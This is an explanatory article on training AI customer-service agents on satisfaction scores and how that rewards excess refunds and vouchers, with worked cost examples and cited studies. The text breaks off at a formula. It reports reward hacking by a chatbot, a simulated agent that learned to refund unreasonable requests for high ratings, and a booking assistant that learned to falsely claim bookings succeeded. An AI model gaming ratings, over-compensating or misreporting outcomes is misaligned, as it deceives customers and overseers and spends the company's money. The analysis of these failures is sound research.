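# Customer satisfaction scores as training targets for AI service agents: excess compensation and how to prevent it

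## What satisfaction scores measure and how AI agents learn from them

A customer satisfaction score (usually shortened to CSAT) is calculated from short surveys that a company sends people after they contact customer service. Managers have long used it to judge call centres, and many now also use it to judge AI systems. These are language models that chat with customers, look up their orders and, in some firms, pay refunds. Such a system is called a service agent, and the staff who work beside it are called human agents. The score measures how customers felt about a contact but not what the company spent to make them feel that way, and this omission starts to matter when developers use the score to decide how the service agent behaves.

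A customer pays €60 for a pair of shoes and another €5 for delivery by Thursday, but the shoes come the following Monday. She complains in the shop's website chat. The service agent sees that the courier missed the date, apologises and refunds the €5, which the shop's terms promise for any late express parcel. That refund is her entitlement, meaning what the law or the company's published terms require it to give her. She is still annoyed, so the agent adds a €15 voucher. The voucher is goodwill, since the shop owed her nothing more. Both are concessions, a word that covers anything of value a company gives to settle a complaint. A minute after the chat closes, a pop-up appears for her to rate her satisfaction with the help she received on a scale of 1 to 5, and she chooses 5.

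The 5 goes into the score and the €20 does not. The usual formula counts favourable answers, which on a five-point scale means the 4s and 5s:

CSAT = (respondents who answer 4 or 5 ÷ all respondents) × 100%

Suppose forty customers answer in a week, with eighteen 5s, twelve 4s, four 3s, two 2s and four 1s. The thirty 4s and 5s count as favourable, so the score is 75%. Some companies report the average rating instead, which here is 3.95. If the agent lifts two customers from 3 to 4, the percentage rises to 80% and the average to 4.0. If it turns all twelve 4s into 5s, the percentage stays at 75% but the average rises to 4.25. A voucher that persuades a customer to give a 5 instead of a 4 therefore raises the average without changing the percentage.

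Companies also track several related measures. For net promoter score, customers rate how likely they are to recommend the company on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. Customer effort score measures how hard customers say they had to work to get their problem dealt with. Resolution rate is the share of contacts that end with the problem solved, whatever the customer thought of the experience.

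### The parts of a service agent

The agent in the shoe example needs a language model, the text of company policy, access to customer records, and tools that act on an account. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how these fit together at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. The language model runs in a loop. It reads the conversation, either writes a reply or calls a tool, reads what the tool returns, and continues until the case is finished or it needs another reply from the customer. To give the model company policy, Nubank's staff rewrite the operating procedures they once wrote for human agents as numbered routines that the model follows step by step.

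Nubank's card-delivery agent answers customers who ask where their new bank card is. It has tools to look up the customer's profile, check tracking data and order a replacement card. Its first version could only search help pages and transfer customers to a human, and engineers later added the ability to take actions. A refund tool works the same way as the card tool. The model writes a command with an amount and an account, and ordinary software executes it.

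In such a system, the same model can both talk to customers and pay them. *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (2025), a technical report by the LongCat Interaction Team at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, explains that the team once used separate models for dialogue and for choosing tools, and found that the agent's words and actions did not match. The team fixed this by having one model produce the reply and the tool command together in a single block of structured text. As a result, training that changes how the agent speaks can also change how it acts.

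### How a score becomes a target

A company wants customer service to solve problems at a sensible cost and keep customers buying, but this goal is hard to measure. The satisfaction score is a proxy for it, meaning a measurable quantity used in its place. A proxy is fairly harmless when the company only monitors it. It becomes a target when developers change the agent to raise it, which they can do in at least four ways.

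The most direct way to train an agent on satisfaction scores is reinforcement learning. The model tries out responses, each response gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Microsoft used a simple version of this in its support chatbot years before today's language models. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the bot learned whether to offer a solution immediately, ask a clarifying question or give up. After giving its answer, the bot asked whether the solution had helped. The customer could answer yes or no, or not answer, and that response was the main reward. Transfers to human agents cost Microsoft money, but the team only tracked the number of transfers and did not train on it. Leaving this cost out of the reward could do little harm because the bot gave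 out help pages, not money.

Meta has gone further with its general-purpose chatbot, which is not a customer service system. Users put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict which messages would earn a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. With the heart reward at its heavier setting, hearts rose by 28% in a live test. When trained too hard for hearts, the chatbot also began repeating affectionate goodbyes, a small case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without serving its intended goal. The rating can also come from a language model. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains an assistant to maximise the average rating that a simulated user, itself a language model,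 gives over a conversation.

Companies that apply reinforcement learning to customer service have tended to use rewards other than customer satisfaction. VentureBeat reports that Intercom, which sells a service agent named Fin, trained its model on whether cases were really resolved. One of Meituan's reward formulas adds four terms, for the right solution, the right piece of company knowledge, an appropriate reply and a reasonable length of reasoning. None of these developers reports using customers' live ratings as the reward for an agent that can pay refunds, although every part of that worrying combination exists.

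Satisfaction also enters the training of a working service agent by a less direct route, imitation. Developers collect past conversations, keep the good ones and train the model to produce more like them, so the definition of "good" sets the training target. At Meituan, human annotators check whether the solution was correct and the conversation well conducted, while simulated users, or people playing the part of users, judge satisfaction. The agent is trained to imitate conversations that pass all three checks. If the solution was right but the user was unhappy or the dialogue clumsy, the team can have another model rewrite the reply, then train the agent to prefer the new version to the old. Conversations with a wrong solution are discarded. One of the company's two satisfaction metrics rose from 27% to 53% over the whole procedure.

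The order of Meituan's checks offers some protection against excess compensation. If annotators count an undeserved refund as a wrong solution, that conversation does not become a model for future ones, even if the customer was delighted. Goodwill payments are harder to control this way because an optional voucher is rarely "wrong". *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) describes a laboratory version of the same approach. Researchers kept simulated complaint dialogues that scored at least 3 on every dimension of fairness, screened them by hand, and trained a small model on the remaining 5,125 examples.

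Companies can also leave the model unchanged and choose between versions of the agent, which is the best-documented approach in practice. Nubank tested ten variants of its card-delivery agent on real customers, starting each with 1% of traffic and allowing that share to grow. It compared them with its older system on self-service rate (the share of cases that need no human) and transactional net promoter score, which is based on a recommendation question put to customers right after a support contact. The best variants beat the original by 37 percentage points on that score. OpenAI describes Intercom running similar live tests of resolution rates and customer satisfaction when it moved from one OpenAI model to the next.

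Choosing between versions of an agent by satisfaction score can make the agent more generous even without any training. Suppose two versions have identical instructions except for one sentence about vouchers, which is slightly less strict in the second. The second version will probably score higher on satisfaction. If the team doesn't also compare how much the two versions paid out, it will keep the less strict sentence without having decided to be more generous.

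The last route is memory. Some agents store notes on earlier cases and consult them when a similar one comes up, so their behaviour can change while the underlying model stays the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran such an agent through 100 rounds of simulated customer service and tested it on ten new requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour on the tests was steady until round 60, when it abruptly became much worse. According to the logs, some time after round 50 the agent had refunded a customer whose request was unreasonable and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings, which plausibly caused the decline. This simulation, which used one underlying model, shows that an agent can learn to over-refund through memory and that a single well-rated mistake can be enough, but it is not evidence that any company's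 live agent has done the same.

### What the score leaves out

Satisfaction scores most obviously omit the cost of the settlement. In *The Hidden Cost of 'Making It Right' in Customer Experience*, Ankit Agrawal, a marketing manager at the American telecoms company Verizon, describes how subscription businesses separate that cost from its cause. A human agent grants a credit to calm a customer, and the finance department later sees lower revenue without knowing about the conversation behind it. Agrawal argues that staff judged on speed and CSAT learn that a credit ends a tense chat quickly and well. The article is an opinion piece and gives no data for this claim, but the incentive it describes is plausible and doesn't depend on the agent being human.

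Satisfaction surveys also miss the customers who don't answer them. *Surveys Without Questions* (2020) lists this first among the surveys' weaknesses, because firms draw conclusions about all customers from the ratings of very few. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) studied a month of support contacts from a large consumer-goods firm. Of 8,880 contacts, 537 came with a rating, about 6%. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, read every transcript and estimate how satisfied the customer was. The estimates averaged 3.62 out of 5 for customers who answered the survey and 2.91 for those who did not.

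Both numbers are a model's estimates, which the researchers could check only against customers who had left a rating, and those customers were generally happier. The researchers also work for Dimension Labs, whose software made the estimates. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is easier to trust because the customers who left no rating also appeared to have worked harder to get answers.

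A fixed gap between survey scores and actual satisfaction would do little damage, because a company that knew its survey ran 0.7 points high could subtract 0.7. The gap is harder to correct when the agent's behaviour changes who answers. In a hypothetical case, an agent handles 1,000 chats and leaves 600 customers satisfied and 400 dissatisfied. If 10% of the satisfied customers and 5% of the dissatisfied ones answer the survey, the company gets 60 favourable answers and 20 unfavourable ones. CSAT is then 75%, although only 60% of all customers were satisfied.

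Now the developers try a version that gives a surprise €5 voucher to 200 of the customers who were already satisfied. The voucher makes them more willing to answer the survey, and one in five does. They send 40 favourable answers, the other 400 satisfied customers send another 40, and the dissatisfied customers still send 20 unfavourable ones. CSAT is now 80%, five points higher than before. The company has spent €1,000 on vouchers, but the number of satisfied customers has not changed. A developer who compares the two versions on CSAT alone will pick the second.

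Satisfaction scores also miss whatever happens after the survey. The customer with the late shoes answered within a minute of the chat closing, before she or the company could know whether she would shop there again. Agrawal points out that a subscriber who is pleased by a refund today can still cancel tomorrow. *Surveys Without Questions* derived a substitute rating from customers' clicks on a website, and this rating predicted purchases better than survey ratings did. The result comes from one method and one dataset, but it fits the general complaint that a survey records a customer's mood at a single moment.

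Ratings also combine customers' opinions of the service and the product. In nearly 5% of the contacts that Hong and Potteiger studied, the model classified the transcript as good handling of a bad product, such as a courteous exchange about pet food that had made an animal ill. Customers can also give high ratings when the service does little for them. One customer whose order had arrived incomplete gave the chat a 5 even though the assistant could only take down the details. In the shoe case, the courier was at fault. The service agent cannot make a courier punctual, but it can offer a concession, which is one of the few things it can do that might change the customer's rating.

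In the same data, money rarely appeared to decide how customers felt. GPT-4.1 also classified the main reason for the customer's mood in each contact. Among its high-confidence classifications, about 1% were company policy or compensation, compared with 25% for whether the problem got resolved. Many of this firm's customers were asking where to buy a product or what had happened to a free sample, so there was not much to refund. The share could be a good deal higher for an airline or a food-delivery service.

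### Simulated customers and model judges

Real customer ratings are scarce and slow to collect, so developers often replace them with ratings from a language model. The model may play the customer and give its own rating, or it may act as a judge and score a finished conversation it took no part in. Each method has its own errors, so neither is equivalent to a customer survey.

A simulated customer always answers, which removes non-response, but the developers decide what sort of person is answering. *RLVER* (2025), a study of training empathetic agents on the emotional reactions of simulated users, compares two such characters. The ordinary one can respond well to general encouragement even when the agent has not addressed its aims, so an agent trained on it can succeed with kind words alone. The demanding one gives credit only when the agent addresses its aims, and it reveals less about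 what they are. Neither is guaranteed to respond to a €15 voucher as a real shopper would, and neither has later purchases to measure. Developers still have a practical reason to rely on the simulated customer's own opinion. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, assistants that learned from it did better than those that learned from an outside judge, and needed less computing power.

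Judges make a different kind of mistake. In the consumer-goods study, GPT-4.1's estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with customers' own ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. The model and the customer were at least two points apart in 83 chats, all of which Hong and Potteiger read. When the model rated a chat too high, it was usually because the assistant sounded polished. For example, one customer asked where to buy a product, and the assistant kept politely offering guidance without naming a shop. The model estimated a rating of 4, but the customer had given 1. An agent trained on this judge would therefore learn to sound polished. When the model rated a chat too low, it was mostly because the problem was left unsolved, while the customer gave credit for a competent handover.

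Careful design can make AI judges more reliable. At Nubank, the judges answer narrow questions, such as whether the agent failed to reissue a card when it should have. With the first, hand-written instructions, judges built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 barely agreed beyond chance (0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The team then had software rewrite the instructions using explanations from its human analysts, and the pairs of models that Gupta and colleagues single out agreed at 0.75 to 0.95. Agent variants that failed fewer of these checks also tended to do better with real customers. A judge can therefore predict a satisfaction score fairly well, but it then leaves out what the score leaves out, including the cost of compensation.

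### What an average can hide

A company's CSAT is an average over very different conversations, so it can stay the same while scores rise for some kinds of conversation and fall for others. An experiment on Taobao, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, shows this most clearly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results, and *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, explains them in plain language. For 17 days in August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 human agents to work with or without an AI system that handled standardised requests. The 302 agents with the system supervised it, stepped in when it got stuck, and handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 worked without it. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 17% received a rating, and the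 share of customers who rated was similar in both groups.

Over all chats, ratings did not change by a statistically significant amount. The estimate was +0.055 on the five-point scale. A manager with only that number would conclude that customers had not minded the AI. Yet in the chats that qualified for AI handling, ratings fell by 0.41. In the rest they rose by 0.09, probably because human agents with fewer routine cases could give more attention to each difficult one. The qualifying chats made up only 5.8% of the total, so the large fall vanished in the average:

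0.058 × (−0.41) + 0.942 × 0.09 ≈ +0.06

The fall was uneven as well. Wang and colleagues matched chats that the AI had started with similar ones that humans had handled throughout.

| How the AI-started chat went | Number of chats | Change in rating against similar human-handled chats |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software called in a human because the AI could not solve the problem | 4,879 | −0.01 (not significant) |
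| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | −0.52 |
| The AI finished alone | 3,874 | −0.86 |
| Monitoring software called in a human because the customer was frustrated | 954 | −0.93 |

Customers whose chats the AI finished alone were no more likely than the comparison group to come back within a week about the same problem, which suggests that the AI had solved it about as often as a human would. They still rated the chat 0.86 points lower, which the researchers attributed to how the AI communicated. Training the system on these ratings would have pushed it to close that gap by any means available, even though the gap had little to do with solving problems. The experiment tracked chat length, ratings and repeat contacts, but not the money that customers received.

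An average satisfaction score also changes when the mix of cases changes. Gupta and colleagues mention that a company can usually raise its score by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to humans and leaving the easy cases to the AI. This lowers the company's self-service rate and doesn't make the AI any better at the job.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company often cited as a cautionary tale, put too much weight on cost by its chief executive's account, which is the reverse of training an agent on satisfaction and leaving cost out. In 2024 it said that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 human agents, and much faster. By May 2025 it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, as Ivanova (2025) reported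 for Fortune in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. The Tuck School attributes the change to AI agents that struggled with complex problems and nuanced conversations. That would fit the Taobao pattern, but Fortune's report has no satisfaction scores by type of case that could confirm it. A Klarna spokesperson also told the magazine that the company was still "very much" AI-first.

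## When a refund or discount pays for itself

The customer whose shoes were late received €20. The shop owed her €5 of that whether or not she ever bought from it again, and an agent that withheld it because she seemed unlikely to return would be denying her money she was entitled to. The other €15 was goodwill, and a company can reasonably ask what it gets in return.

What it hopes to get is future business. A goodwill payment makes financial sense when

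Δp × m > c + e

where Δp is the rise in the chance of keeping the customer, m is the profit margin the company expects on that customer's future purchases, c is the cost of the concession and e is the expected cost of any further claims it invites. If the left side is smaller than the right, the payment is an over-generous settlement. Suppose the voucher makes the customer 5 percentage points more likely to stay, and a customer who stays brings in €200 of margin. The voucher then earns €10 on average, so it is over-generous if it costs the shop €15, even before anyone makes a further claim.

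Economists have derived almost the same rule from a theory of why firms apologise. In the model of Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, a customer who has had a bad experience cannot tell whether the firm is unreliable or was merely unlucky. A costly apology helps her decide. An unreliable firm will probably lose her sooner or later, so it has less to gain from paying to keep her now. She stays if her belief that the firm is a good one, b, is higher than her opinion of the alternative, and F(b) is the probability that this happens. With a profit of π per customer and an apology that costs κ, the firm should apologise when

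π × [F(b with an apology) − F(b without one)] > κ

The bracketed term corresponds to Δp, and π corresponds to m. The model has no term for further claims, but it predicts that free apologies achieve little, because every firm can afford to make them.

### A late order

An invented example illustrates the rule. A customer's $30 order arrives late, and the company's terms don't promise compensation for late delivery, so anything it gives is goodwill. The service agent can offer an apology, which costs nothing and satisfies 60% of customers; a $5 credit, which satisfies 70%; or a full refund, which satisfies 80%. Let v be the extra future margin, in dollars, that the company can expect from a satisfied customer compared with a dissatisfied one.

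Out of 100 such customers, the credit satisfies ten more than the apology does and costs $500, so it is the better choice only if 10v exceeds 500, or v exceeds 50. The refund satisfies another ten customers but costs a further $2,500, so it is better than the credit only if v exceeds 250.

| Value of v | Gain per case from the credit, compared with an apology | Gain per case from the refund, compared with an apology | Best choice |
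|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | −$1 | −$22 | Apology |
| $100 | $5 | −$10 | Credit |
| $200 | $15 | $10 | Credit |
| $300 | $25 | $30 | Refund |

In the third row, at $200, a manager who compares refunds only with apologies will find that refunds make money, and may never notice that a $5 credit would make more. Each increase in compensation has to earn back its own extra cost. The refund has the highest satisfaction score in every row.

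The hard part in practice is estimating v. If satisfied customers are 20 percentage points more likely to stay than dissatisfied ones, and a customer who stays is worth $200 in margin, then v is $40 and the apology is the best choice. Developers who subtract the cost of concessions from the reward during training also have to estimate v, because the weight they give each dollar, usually written λ, implies a value for it. A credit costs the company less than its face value, since some customers never use it and the rest spend it on goods that cost the company less than their price. If a $5 credit costs $3 on average, it beats the apology once v passes $30, and the refund needs a higher v, above $270.

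### The case for generosity

Marketing researchers call a company's response to its own mistakes "service recovery", and many have argued that it is worth the effort. Hart, Heskett and Sasser made the boldest version of this argument in 1990, when they wrote that a good recovery can make a customer like the company more than if nothing had gone wrong.

Much of the later research explains customers' reactions by three kinds of fairness. Distributive fairness concerns what the customer gets, such as the $5 credit. Procedural fairness concerns how the company reaches that outcome, including how much time and effort the process takes her. Interactional fairness concerns how she is treated, such as whether the agent is honest and polite. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* scores AI agents on the same three scales. Only distributive fairness necessarily costs the company money in each case,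 so a company can often make a settlement feel fairer without making it larger.

*A Model of Customer Satisfaction with Service Encounters Involving Failure and Recovery* (Smith, Bolton and Wagner, 1999) reports a study in which people imagined failures at a restaurant or hotel they had recently visited and rated different responses. Customers preferred a remedy that matched the type of failure, in an amount that matched its size. A refund therefore suits someone the company has overcharged better than someone its staff have insulted. The finding supports compensating customers properly when they have lost money, but not refunding a whole order because it came half an hour late.

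Paying too little is also risky. Naseem, Dutta and Yaprak (2024), in *Finding the Sweet Spots*, gave people at an American university written scenarios about a defective coat and a delayed flight, and varied the compensation. Offers below what people expected, a range the researchers called the "insult zone", could make them angry and want to complain to others. People reacted better when the company offered compensation before the customer asked, but this advantage shrank as the amount grew. This suggests that a prompt, modest offer can achieve some of the effect of a larger one. Because the events were imagined, the exact amounts would not carry over to a real shop.

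Schaefers et al. found that as compensation rises, further increases add less and less to customers' satisfaction with the recovery. After a failure that affected a whole group, satisfaction levelled off at a lower payment when the company compensated the customers as a group rather than individually, because group members compared what they got. In the late-order example, too, the first $5 satisfies ten more customers in a hundred, but satisfying the next ten takes another $25.

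The service recovery paradox is the idea that a customer can end up happier after a failure than before it. There is some evidence for it, but the evidence is mixed. *Service Recovery Paradox* (de Matos, Henrique and Rossi, 2007), a meta-analysis, combined studies that compared customers who had received an excellent recovery with customers who had suffered no failure, or compared the same customers before the failure and after the recovery. Across 18 comparisons and about 7,500 people, customers were more satisfied after a recovery, with a correlation of 0.125, where 0 would mean no difference.

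Hotels account for much of that result. The correlation was 0.50 in the four hotel comparisons, 0.04 in the five restaurant comparisons and −0.06 in the nine for other services. An online shop or delivery company therefore has little reason to expect the paradox. Earlier studies that de Matos and colleagues review also suggest that the paradox is more likely when the failure is minor, is the customer's first with that company, and seems unlikely to happen again.

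Lenient return policies offer another argument for generosity. A company that publishes a promise of free returns entitles customers to what would have been goodwill, but it may also win sales before anything has gone wrong. The break-even rule for a single complaint leaves out those sales. The National Retail Federation (NRF), an American trade body, and Happy Returns, a company that handles returns, surveyed shoppers and retailers for *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025). In the survey, 82% of shoppers said free returns were important when they bought online, and 57% said they had stopped using a retailer after it began charging for returns, up from 40% a year earlier.

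Retailers that had introduced return fees reported more mixed results. Of these, 37% said they had lost customers over the fees and 24% had seen sales fall, but 53% reported fewer returns and 43% said the fees had recovered some revenue. A 2026 survey for Loop, which sells returns software, also had mixed results. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Return policies are increasingly deciding where Americans shop online*, 63% of shoppers had abandoned a purchase or a retailer because of a return policy, while 46% said that fees made them choose more carefully, which could save a retailer money. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and both involve companies that profit when retailers worry about returns. They make it plausible that strict policies reduce sales, but they don't show by how much.

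### The Uber experiment

Field experiments can measure how customers' spending changes after a concession, and the largest one here comes from Uber. Halperin and colleagues, three of whom worked for the company, followed 1.5 million riders in six large American markets in 2017. Riders entered the experiment when a trip's delay beyond the app's estimate was among the longest 5% in that city, usually 10 to 15 minutes. In a separate comparison, the researchers had found that riders who had very late trips later spent 5% to 10% less on Uber than similar riders who arrived on time.

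The researchers randomly assigned riders to eight groups. One group received no email, and the other seven received one an hour after the trip. The email contained a plain apology, an admission of fault, a promise to do better, or no apology. Four of the groups also received a $5 coupon for a later ride. The researchers then tracked each rider's spending, net of discounts, for 84 days.

| Email | Change in net spending after 7 days | After 84 days |
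|---|---|---|
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Plain apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Plain apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Admission of fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Admission of fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Promise to do better | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Promise to do better and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

Of these estimates, only the three highest at 7 days and the +1.1% at 84 days were statistically significant. But when the researchers combined the three apologies without a coupon, spending was significantly lower than in the control group by day 84. The coupon did more for spending than the wording of the apologies, as the theory predicts, but only about 30% of riders opened the emails, so this was a weak test of the wording. Even the coupon recovered only a small part of the 5% to 10% that a very late trip appeared to cost.

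Halperin and colleagues conclude that the coupon yielded a positive return, because riders spent more even after the discount. But drivers take a share of every fare, so Uber keeps only part of that extra spending. In the simple averages for the first week, riders who received only the coupon took $47.22 worth of rides, compared with $46.60 in the control group, and used about 30 cents more in discounts. Uber therefore gave up about 30 cents per rider to gain 62 cents in fares. Unless it kept about half of each extra dollar, the coupon lost money that week and would have needed the later, less certain gains to break even.

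Timing also seems to matter. In a parallel experiment, a $5 promotion that Uber sent at random moments did significantly worse than the coupon sent after a late trip, although the two offers had different terms. The researchers also cite an experiment at Via, a rival ride service, where a $5 credit raised spending after a frustrating ride but not at other times. However, Via's gains came from credits given after late pickups, and it saw none after late arrivals, the problem Uber was compensating for.

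For a company that handles many complaints, the most useful result is that repeated apologies can reduce a customer's spending. The researchers took some of the riders who had received the promise to do better and sent a second apology to half of those who had another late trip, and a third to half of those who had yet another. The first apology with a coupon raised net spending by about 2% over the following week. The second made no significant difference. Riders who got a third apology with a coupon spent significantly less than riders who had also had three late trips but received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues think that an apology works as a promise, and that a customer who sees it broken thinks worse of the company than if the company had not apologized. These emails contained an explicit promise, so the harm may be smaller when a company pays without making one.

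### Why the money may not come back

The break-even rule depends on customers staying, and satisfaction doesn't reliably predict whether they will. In the meta-analysis, the recovered customers were more satisfied than those who had experienced no failure, but they did not intend to buy more. Across 12 comparisons, the correlation with repurchase intentions was −0.07, slightly short of statistical significance. A company that looked only at its satisfaction survey could conclude that a failure followed by a generous recovery was better for business than getting the order right.

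The result is weaker evidence against generous compensation than it first appears, because it compares recovered customers with customers whose service never failed. A company deciding on a credit has already failed the customer and needs to know what will happen if it pays nothing. If an excellent recovery leaves people about as willing to buy as they would have been without the failure, it may have repaired most of the damage. The studies don't show how much of that repair came from money and how much from speed or courtesy. They also measured buying intentions, which are weaker evidence than Uber's records of what riders spent.

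Ratings and purchases may respond to different remedies. Halperin and colleagues discuss an experiment on an auction site in which a plain apology improved customers' ratings of a seller more than money did, whereas at Uber money did more than a plain apology to increase spending. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the auction seller offered the money in return for a changed rating, which customers may have taken for a bribe. They are still a reason not to treat a concession's effect on the score as an estimate of Δp.

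Agrawal argues that subscription companies that spend heavily on goodwill credits rarely see a matching fall in cancellations. He puts such credits at 2% to 3% of revenue, which would be a large sum at a telecoms company, but he gives no source for either claim.

Dishonest claims add to the cost. Retailers in the NRF survey expected customers to return $849.9 billion of goods in 2025, or 15.8% of sales, and those that track fraud classed 9% of returns as fraudulent. If fraudulent returns are worth as much on average as honest ones, that comes to about $76 billion. The 9% excludes clothes that people wear once and send back. It also excludes returns from people who order several sizes and keep one, which most shops allow. Among shoppers, 45% said it was acceptable to bend the rules on a return. In Loop's survey, 44% admitted giving an inaccurate reason for a return and 31% admitted sending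 back a different item. Among the retailers Loop surveyed, 62% named false claims of damaged or missing products as one of the most common kinds of fraud. A service agent in a chat is especially exposed to these claims because it may have no item to inspect.

In NRF's *Rethinking return fraud in retail* (2026), Happy Returns chief executive David Sobie says that nearly one in five fraudulent orders in his company's data for the year so far came from coordinated networks, which recruit on social media and share methods that work. A service agent that handles similar complaints in similar ways would be a convenient target for them, because a story that wins a refund once will probably win it again.

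These figures cannot go directly into the break-even rule. They come from a trade body and from companies that sell fraud protection, and they concern returned goods more than goodwill credits. They also count all fraud, including fraud that may occur under any policy, such as returning an empty box, while e covers only the extra claims that a concession encourages. The NRF survey is also inconclusive on whether stricter terms reduce fraud. Among retailers that had introduced return fees, 42% said fraud had fallen and 44% said it had risen.

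Honest customers can also learn to claim more often. Agrawal describes subscribers who learn which words produce a credit and come to treat a ten-minute chat as a way to earn $15. He gives no figures, but even a moderate habit would change the late-order example. Suppose each settlement leads, on average, to 0.4 further claims in all, and the company settles them the same way without gaining any extra loyalty. The credit then costs a total of $7 and the refund $42. The credit beats the apology only if v exceeds 70, up from 50, and the refund beats the credit only if v exceeds 350, up from 250.

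Higher expectations cause a different kind of harm, which an ordinary comparison of remedies can miss. De Matos and colleagues explain that customers judge a recovery against what they expected. Suppose that after a year of routine $5 credits, customers with late orders have come to expect one. An apology alone now satisfies only 50% of them, and the credit satisfies 60%. A test of the two would still find that the credit raises satisfaction by ten percentage points, as before. But the company would now be paying $5 a case for the 60% satisfaction rate it once got with an apology alone.

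## How training on satisfaction rewards excess compensation

In the late-order example, the best response depended on v, the extra future margin that a satisfied customer brings in. Training on satisfaction alone takes v out of the decision. If S is the share of customers whom a response satisfies and c is its cost, the company wants the agent to choose the response with the highest value of

v × S − c

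A reward with no cost term c ranks the responses by S alone, which in effect treats a satisfied customer as worth an unlimited amount. The refund scores 0.80, the credit 0.70 and the apology 0.60, so training favours the refund whether v is $4 or $4,000. Giving satisfaction a smaller weight doesn't change the ranking, because the reward has no other term.

### One learning step

Reinforcement learning moves an agent toward offering refunds through many small adjustments. Group-relative reinforcement learning, a common form, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, used it to train a food-delivery agent at Meituan. They sampled four dialogues per group, and the reward included the satisfaction score that a simulated customer gave at the end of each dialogue.

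Suppose an agent handles the same late order four times and its only reward is the customer's rating. The method converts each rating into an "advantage" by subtracting the average of the four ratings, here 4.25, and dividing by their standard deviation, about 0.83.

| What the agent did | Rating | Rating minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologised | 3 | −1.25 | −1.5 |
| Gave a $5 credit | 4 | −0.25 | −0.3 |
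| Refunded the $30 order | 5 | +0.75 | +0.9 |
| Refunded the $30 order | 5 | +0.75 | +0.9 |

Training then makes everything in the two refund dialogues a little more likely, including the command that pays the money, and everything in the other two a little less likely. The credit becomes less likely even though its rating of 4 counts as favourable in CSAT. If the developers rewarded favourable answers instead of ratings, the credit and both refunds would get the same advantage, +0.6, and training on this group would not favour refunds over the credit. Over many complaints, the agent would still shift towards refunds, because they satisfy 80% of customers and credits satisfy 70%.

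Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the ratings are. Ratings of 4.8, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.0 would produce exactly the same four advantages as those in the table. Training therefore reinforces a refund that raises the rating by a tenth of a point as strongly as one that raises it by a full point, and neither calculation includes the refund's $30 cost.

The method needs simulated customers because a real customer cannot go through the same complaint four times. Simulation makes concessions easier to discover during training, because the customer and the problem stay the same across a group of dialogues. In live ratings, a refund's effect is mixed up with differences between customers and problems.

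### Why a refund is easier to learn than a solution

The agent could also sometimes earn a 5 by handling the complaint well, but giving a refund is easier to learn. A good diagnosis takes several correct steps. An agent that gets each of five steps right 70% of the time completes all five in only 17% of attempts, and training can reinforce only the successes that occur. A refund takes one command, and the same command works for late parcels, cold food and missing items, so what the agent learns from one kind of complaint applies to the others. The customer also sees the money before she rates the chat, but she may not find out for days whether a technical fix has worked.

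Training on satisfaction scores rewards excess compensation only if customers give higher ratings when they receive more compensation, the agent can grant it, and the reward doesn't account for its cost.

Ratings don't always rise with compensation. If all four dialogues in a group get the same rating, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. Training does little to favour refunds at a company whose customers mostly want information, like the consumer-goods firm whose support contacts seldom depended on compensation. Ratings can also level off. If a $5 credit already gets a 5, raising it to $30 earns the agent no additional reward.

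An agent without a refund tool cannot learn to pay more refunds, but training still rewards higher ratings, which may change what it tells customers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a booking assistant whose booking tool returned an error. Simulated users could not see the error and tended to give poor feedback when the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In other dialogues, it questioned whether the trip was a good idea. A service agent that cannot pay a refund might similarly learn to promise one.

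Including the cost of compensation in the reward changes the result. If developers subtract a tenth of a rating point for every dollar, the four rewards in the table become 3, 3.5, 2 and 2. The credit now has the highest advantage, +1.3, and both refunds have −1.0. The subtraction has to cover every kind of concession, because if it covers refunds but not vouchers, the agent can learn to hand out vouchers.

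### The same problem in staff pay

Economists have studied a similar problem in bonuses for workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered people who divide their attention between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy and attention to detail. The contractor's pay is

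pay = α × measured result + β

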